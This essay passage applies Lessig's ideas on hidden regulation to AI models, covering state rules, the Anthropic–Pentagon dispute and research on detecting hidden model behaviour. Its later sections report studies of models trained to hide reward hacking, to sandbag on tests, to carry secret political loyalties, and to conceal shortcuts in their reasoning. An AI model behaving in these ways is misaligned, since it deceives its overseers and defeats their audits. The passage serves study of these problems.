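### A doctor's advice

Lessig's example of control that people don't notice is a Reagan administration rule about abortion. The administration wanted fewer abortions, but it could not ban them under the Constitution as the Supreme Court then read it. It could have put up posters in the family planning clinics it helped to fund. Instead, it forbade the clinics' doctors to discuss abortion as a method of family planning. If a patient asked, the doctor was to say that the clinic did not consider abortion appropriate for that purpose. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991).

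Lessig objected that a patient would probably mistake the government's policy for a medical opinion, because patients trust their doctor but discount a poster as politics. He thought software made "*Rust* writ large" possible, because people rarely realise that somebody chose the limits in a program.

The government had publicly announced the rule in *Rust*, though, and its opponents fought it up to the Supreme Court. But a patient listening to her doctor had no sign that the government had limited what he could tell her, so publishing a rule doesn't fully answer Lessig's objection. A chatbot resembles the doctor more than most software does, because people ask it for advice and it replies in sentences that don't mention a regulator.

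An Internet executive who read one of Lessig's articles replied that companies' code was preferable to the government's as long as the companies did not "carry guns and badges". That preference is reasonable, but the case for it is weaker when governments regulate indirectly, because the government may have ordered the company to write the code.

### The limits Lessig proposed

Lessig did not object to indirect regulation in general, but he proposed two limits on it. The first was transparency: "The state has no right to hide its agenda." A government that can reach its goal openly should not choose a hidden method.

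The second was that a rule about code should not reach further than its purpose requires. For example, mobile phone companies had a good reason to report where emergency callers were. The FBI then pushed for them to record the location of every call, and Lessig wrote that the companies ended up building systems to keep data that helped only the government.

Lessig thought that if the government itself uses the software, transparency may require it to publish the source code. In 1997 the FBI announced Carnivore, a system for collecting a named suspect's emails under a court order. The contract let the supplier keep the code secret, so the public had to take the FBI's word that Carnivore collected no one else's emails.

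Mayer-Schönberger argued that Lessig overvalues transparency because he assumes that buyers and sellers are equally well informed. The criticism applies to politics too. Knowing about a rule helps people most when they can vote against it, challenge it in court or switch to another product.

### China's question banks

China publishes its rules for AI models, but its citizens cannot vote out the government that makes them. Regulations from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how companies should meet such demands:

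- **Training data.** The company samples each source before using it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it must not use that source.
- **Replies.** At least 90 percent of sampled replies must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. Testers sample 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that it should refuse, and 300 from another bank of at least 500 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample (285 questions) and at most 5 percent of the second (15 questions).

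The upper limit on refusals protects users from the kind of over-refusal that troubled the Swiss court clerks, but it could also make censorship harder to notice. DeepSeek's R1 usually answered awkward questions with a set statement of the official position. Such a reply is not a refusal, so it would not count towards the 5 percent. R1 came out before the standard took effect, so the standard cannot have caused this behaviour, but it gives companies little reason to change it.

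An overall limit on refusals also does not show which questions a model refuses. If ten of the 300 answerable questions concerned one ethnic minority, a model that refused only those ten would have a refusal rate of 3.3 percent, well under the limit.

It is unclear whose rule this is, because DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but it supports the official registration of services that could shape public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

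### The American government as a customer

The US government has used its buying power to influence how AI models behave. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's replies unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

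That last exception is close to Lessig's first limit, since it allows a slant that users can see. But the word "intentionally" leaves out slants that models pick up by accident, as the models that leaned towards Biden in the experiment with American voters may have done. The neutrality principle also names only one dogma, so a company that wants federal contracts has a clearer reason to remove signs of that dogma than of its opposite.

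The government would probably violate the First Amendment if it told every AI company which opinions its models may express. It has much more freedom as a buyer, and the order covers only what agencies buy. Whether the order affects other users depends on how companies comply. If a company adds a system prompt to the government's version, other users' models don't change. If it retrains the weights and sells the same model to everybody, the government's preferences affect all of its users.

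A company can show that it follows the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies guidance on applying the order. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) found that the guidance mentions system prompts when discussing training, business controls and changes by other suppliers, but not when discussing how to evaluate models. They took this to mean that the government assumes reading a prompt is enough.

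### The European document

The European Union asks companies to write down how their models should behave, but does not tell them which opinions to avoid. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, those that might cause large-scale harm, the code requires a specification that states the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Evaluators should receive the specification so they can compare the model's behaviour with the stated intentions.

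Neumann and colleagues point out that the code does not require companies to record changes to the system prompt or to repeat the evaluation after a change. An evaluator may therefore be testing against a prompt the company has already replaced. The code also omits any instructions a business may add when it builds a product on the model.

Lessig's two limits apply differently to the three measures:

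| Measure | Can the public read the government's rule? | Can a user tell that it shaped a reply? | Could it reach beyond its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard | Yes | Seldom, especially if the reply is a set statement | Yes, because people abroad download models trained to comply |
| US executive order | Yes | Only if the company discloses what it changed | Yes, if a company sells everyone the model it adapted for the government |
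| EU code | Yes, though it doesn't require companies to publish their specifications | Not from the reply itself | Less likely, because it does not prescribe opinions |

### From an instruction to a reply

The American and European measures both treat a system prompt as a guide to what a model will do. Neumann and colleagues checked this assumption against research published between 2022 and 2025. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept the 287 that made a distinct claim about what system prompts and similar instructions achieve. They sorted the claims into eight goals, such as stable behaviour and security, and noted whether each was favourable or critical.

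The papers disagreed about every goal. Some found that ranking instructions by priority keeps a model consistent. Others found that models sometimes follow a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one, lose track of instructions in long conversations, or respond differently when the same instructions are reordered. Neumann and colleagues conclude that officials cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its prompt. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company submits a prompt that reads well and everyone assumes the model obeys it.

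The review collects other researchers' claims and does not test any models, so it does not show how often instructions fail. Newer models probably follow instructions better, but Anthropic's own tests still support the main point. The system prompt that worked so well on Fable 5.1 prevented only about three-fifths of the failures in Opus 5, a difference nobody could have predicted by reading the prompt.

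Neumann and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for evidence of behaviour along with the text, and for a record of changes. China's standard already calls for companies to test a model's replies, and to test them again after an update. Its method is better in this respect, although it serves a government that censors. A government that used the same method to check for political neutrality would have to publish its questions, or at least let outsiders examine them, because whoever writes the questions decides what counts as neutral.

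How much unreliability matters depends on what the government wants. A government that promises the public a neutral or safe model breaks that promise if the instructions often fail, but one that only wants to push opinion in a certain direction can tolerate many failures. Lessig made this point about tracing people online, writing that "perfection is not the standard" and that shifting the default would be enough. The Chinese standard allows up to a tenth of sampled replies to contain a listed risk.

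Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the three measures changes what users think or do. The experiments with slanted writing assistants show that a hidden instruction can shift opinions, at least briefly. A government that could choose the instruction for a popular assistant could use the same method on far more people than any experiment has.

### When the government distrusts the company

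Indirect regulation depends on companies cooperating. Lessig expected them to, since a profitable business rarely wants trouble with its government, but Anthropic refused to cooperate in February 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on 3 March he formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

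The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. It also barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the evidence for these actions "slim", and on 27 August it set aside the designation it was reviewing. Anthropic had claimed in the lawsuit that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

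On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to reject Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law.

The Pentagon has some reason to worry about relying on a model that somebody else trains. Even if Anthropic had agreed to "any lawful use", Claude might have declined some lawful military requests because of its training, and the Pentagon would have had no list of them. Neither a contract nor a system prompt fully determines what a model will do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a supplier creates "operational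 uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

But every developer trains its own models, so this worry alone would justify excluding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Thayer's argument is narrower, because Anthropic had reserved control over some uses. It supports a decision not to buy Claude much better than it supports a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Anthropic's control has also been useful to the government, which relied on it in June when the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn.

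On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

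Anthropic says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Contracts, letters and court records made Anthropic's refusal public. But a company that wanted to avoid the same treatment could quietly retrain its model to suit the government, and its other customers might never learn of the request.

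## Is control by training harder to see than control by code?

If a company quietly retrained its model to please a government, a suspicious customer would find no new line of code. That does not yet show that training hides control better than ordinary software does, because people may want to know four different things about a rule:

- whether there is one
- what it requires
- how it will apply to them
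- who chose it, and why

Someone can know one of these without the others. A driver who passes a speed limit sign knows what the rule requires but not who chose 40 over 50. When a chatbot declines a request, the user knows there is a limit but may not know where it starts.

Most of the software people use is closed, so trained models need comparing with closed software as well as with open source.

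| Question | Closed software | Open software | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people tell that a rule exists? | Sometimes, by testing | Yes, if somebody reads the code | Sometimes, by testing |
| Can they read it? | Only by reverse engineering | Yes | No, though some developers publish the rules they were aiming for |
| Can they predict how it will apply? | Yes, once they know the rule | Yes, though complicated code can surprise its readers | Only as a rate |
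| Can they learn who chose it, and why? | Rarely, without the company's records | Often, from the project's public history of changes | Rarely, and sometimes nobody chose it |

### Volkswagen's test mode

About 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. It checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, because in a laboratory the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed.

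Official tests could not reveal this rule because it was designed to pass them. Researchers at West Virginia University came across the problem without seeing any code, by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before admitting the truth in September 2015.

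The rule stayed hidden for about six years, but once people knew about it they could read it. In 2017 computer scientists who had analysed the cars' engine software published the conditions it checked. Anyone with that list could predict what a car would do. Internal documents and a criminal investigation revealed who had asked for the rule, which the code did not show.

Copyright law had made such analysis riskier. In July 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed an exemption that would have let owners bypass the digital locks on their cars' software, because it feared they would disable the emissions controls. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of disabling the emissions controls in cars it had sold.

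Closed code can therefore be very opaque. Even so, the researchers had two advantages. The law set a numerical limit on emissions, which they could compare with their readings, and the rule in the code affected nearly every journey. Researchers studying an AI model that slanted its advice on one subject, for one kind of user, would have neither advantage.

### Companies that publish their rules

In *The Code Is the Law* (April 1999), Lessig wrote that "Secret laws are not law" and that closed code hides its controls. He did not demand that every company release its source code. He thought the makers of closed software could act responsibly if they would "publish their regulations, so the regulated can choose."

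Several AI developers come closer to this than most software companies ever have. OpenAI revises its Model Spec in dated public versions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. It also published principles for Claude in 2023, and in January 2026 replaced them with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its rules, which source code seldom does.

However, these documents describe what the developer wants. OpenAI has acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover some specialised models.

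The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows both the value and the limits of publishing a prompt. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and began publishing its prompts, which allowed outsiders to see such changes.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler. Its published prompt had recently gained a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but nobody could have worked out from that line what Grok would write. xAI later put most of the blame on an update to the software around the model, in which outdated instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The published prompt may therefore not have contained the instructions that mattered most.

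### Can people tell that a rule exists?

Users often miss a slant in a model's behaviour, but researchers can find one by comparing models, as Catal and colleagues did with coding models' choice of supplier. Deliberately hidden rules are harder to find. Researchers have studied these by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking other people, or an AI investigator, to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then searched the model for anything suspicious. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

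A British government laboratory set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that deliberately do badly on tests, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to do well on them. One team prepared five models, two of which were underperforming on purpose, and gave some of the five harmless quirks, such as double negatives, to mislead the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three that were not underperforming on purpose. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

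Such games involve few models, so luck plays a large part. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests in foreign policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times, with ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which had another AI write a wide range of openings for the model to continue.

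How a model learned a behaviour made a large difference to the investigator's results. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, some more rigorously than others. Across all the tools, the investigator's average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped a little with the easiest group, but on the more rigorously trained models the investigator did worse with them than without them.

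The behaviours in *AuditBench* mostly appeared in a fair range of conversations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a particular politician that appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations with users who already held certain extreme views, and hardly ever with other users. Standard questioning never uncovered it unless the investigators already knew which politician it favoured.

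| Experiment | What the investigators could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | Messages only | 0 of 1 team |
| Taylor and colleagues | Messages and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, and further training | 2 of 5 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Messages only | 35.5% of attempts |
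| Sheshadri and colleagues | Messages and the best additional tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Lamerton and Roger | Messages, without knowing who benefited | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Messages, knowing who benefited | At most 17% |

These rates could mislead in either direction. The people who planted the behaviours were trying to hide them, so accidental slants may be easier to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually over the whole of training. Their investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably do better.

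Access to the training data seems to matter more than clever questioning of the model, but outsiders rarely have that access. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read samples of their training data, and it picked out planted examples even when these were a small share of the total.

For an outsider, control by training is about as hard to see as control by closed software. A programmer could also write a rule that applied only to a few people, and road tests would have missed it. The difference is larger inside the company. An engineer at Volkswagen who wondered about a test mode could have searched the code for it. But an engineer at an AI company who wonders whether a colleague planted a loyalty in the model has to search the training data or investigate the model much as an outsider would.

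### Can anyone read it?

Nobody can read a rule in the weights, so people look for indirect evidence, such as the steps that reasoning models write out.

The reasoning a model writes out is not always a true account of how it reached its answer. In an experiment reported in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025), researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each. The researchers suspect an underlying bias towards yes or no, which the arguments never mentioned. The models tested are now old. Some commercial ones contradicted themselves in this way in up to 13 percent of cases, but DeepSeek's R1 did so in only 0.37 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 0.04 percent when it reasoned before answering.

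Written reasoning may also become less informative if developers penalise what it reveals. In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described how a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, had affected a model's written reasoning during training. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

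If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. By a rough calculation, the number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 800, while the number it left out would have risen from 112 to about 460. Nobody had asked the model to hide anything, but someone relying on its reasoning would have seen a small improvement and missed the increase.

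This was a small run that did not feed into any product. But the report compares it with a similar run without the penalty, in which open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

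More reassuringly, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that leading models are poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which should make deliberate concealment harder. But Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at it, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist. Google's result also did not depend on the model's ability to follow an instruction to conceal, because the training itself had changed what the model wrote.

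Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes while it works on a reply, a field called interpretability. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity representing California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that they had interpreted the activity correctly, because they predicted the effect of the change and then tested it. But studying this single question took a great deal of effort.

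Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a faster method. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of its internal activity into a few English phrases. A second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from those phrases, and training rewards both copies when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt snapshots captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

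The method has helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The English phrases suggested that the model was treating one such user as Russian, although nothing in the message indicated this. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question but not the answer.

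Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training rewards phrases for identifying a state, whether or not they describe it correctly. Suppose the phrases include the claim that the model is using words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" because it has decided to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to rebuild the numbers from the mention of those words alone. The score might have been almost as good if the phrases had given a false reason, for instance that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

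Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the phrases include invented details. They recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods, as they did with the faulty examples. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people need it least, because someone who suspects a hidden aim in a commercial model usually has no independent way to check. That seems a little too pessimistic, since investigators can use the phrases to decide which questions to ask or which training data to examine, as happened in the Russian case. But it is a sound objection to treating the phrases as a transcript of the model's rules.

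The measured benefit is small. Machine Herald (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an AI investigator that searched for the aim Marks and colleagues had planted, without access to the training data. It succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of trials without the phrases and in 12 to 15 percent with them. *Pando* (2026) raises a broader problem for this line of research. Plain questioning can do so well in some tests that it is hard to isolate what the internal tools contribute.

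Trained rules are clearly harder to read than rules in closed code. Volkswagen's rule was hard to get at, but it was written down exactly, and a determined team recovered it. Nobody, including the developer, can yet recover a trained rule exactly.

### Can people predict how it will apply?

If a developer publishes its rules and its models follow them, users do not need to read the weights. Researchers have therefore measured how well models follow the published rules.

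In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues generated test requests for more than 100 published statements about how models should behave, and put them to 16 models from six developers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent, even though the developers' own models judged the responses. AI judges make mistakes, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

The wording of the rules causes some of the trouble. In another experiment from 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that set two legitimate aims against each other, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. They found more than 70,000 in which 12 leading models differed sharply. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec much more often in these scenarios than elsewhere, and AI judges given the document often disagreed about whether a reply complied. Hart would have expected a general rule to leave doubtful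 cases. But a court can settle such a case with a ruling that binds later ones, while each model settles it anew in each reply.

Training can also teach a model things that no rule mentions. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant's replies contained security holes and did not disclose them. The examples had nothing to do with politics or ethics. Yet the new model expressed hostile or harmful views, for example that AI should enslave humans, in about 20 percent of its answers to a set of ordinary open questions. The original GPT-4o never did so. The effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment, disappeared when they used the same insecure code but had the user explain that it was for a computer security class.

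Both the code and the apparent reason for it mattered. Someone who read the training data would have found bad code and might have expected the model to program badly, but would probably not have predicted its hostility.

In a second example, even a careful reader of the training data would have found no sign of the preference it passed on. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a strict format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent afterwards. The effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, appeared only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same weights. That limits its reach, but developers often train a new model on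 the output of a related one.

These experiments suggest that open training data would not fully solve the problem. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was visible in the training data because somebody had written examples of it, but there were no examples of the preference for owls to find.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) write in *Positive Alignment* that even when a developer specifies the right objective, a model may learn a different one that coincided with it during training. For example, a model that scores well for honest answers might have learned to give answers that its graders believe are honest. The two objectives produce the same replies until the graders make a mistake.

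Developers can nevertheless predict a good deal. Anthropic's figure of one harmful request in 213 for Fable 5.1 is a useful prediction for anybody deciding whether to release the model. But a user cannot tell from that rate what will happen to her own request. By contrast, anybody who knew the rule in Volkswagen's software could predict what each car would do on each journey.

Researchers are trying to improve such forecasts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a tendency more common. If the method proves reliable on the largest models, a developer could notice flattery increasing during training instead of learning about it from users, as OpenAI did.

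### Can people learn who chose it, and why?

Open source projects usually keep a public record of who changed each line, and often why. Closed software has such records too, but outsiders rarely see them without a court order or a leak. Developers shape a trained model by choosing examples and reward signals, and their account of how those choices affected its behaviour may be a guess, as OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o flattered users was.

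Sometimes a model follows a rule that nobody chose. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a contested subject, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts about it. The programmer Simon Willison checked the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but, because it was xAI's product, had looked for the views of the company or Musk. People would naturally have suspected an instruction from Musk, and nobody outside the company could have assessed that suspicion without seeing the prompt and the searches. Publication helped in this case by showing that the rule was not in the system prompt.

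Since October 2026, outsiders have had another source of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to leave out certain information. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

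In one of its first reports under closer access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the public version of the risk report could hardly have disputed that point.

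In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could state its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that they are taking METR's word for something they cannot check.

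Some people doubt that METR's word is enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of their employees.

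The point about authority is the stronger one, although the West Virginia researchers had no authority over Volkswagen either. But regulators were willing to act on their results. Volkswagen confessed only after California and the federal government refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars until it explained the readings.

METR does have access to the right place to look for a planted rule. In the experiments with planted aims, investigators did best when they could see the training data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that outside evaluators should help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. METR's November reports, however, were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.
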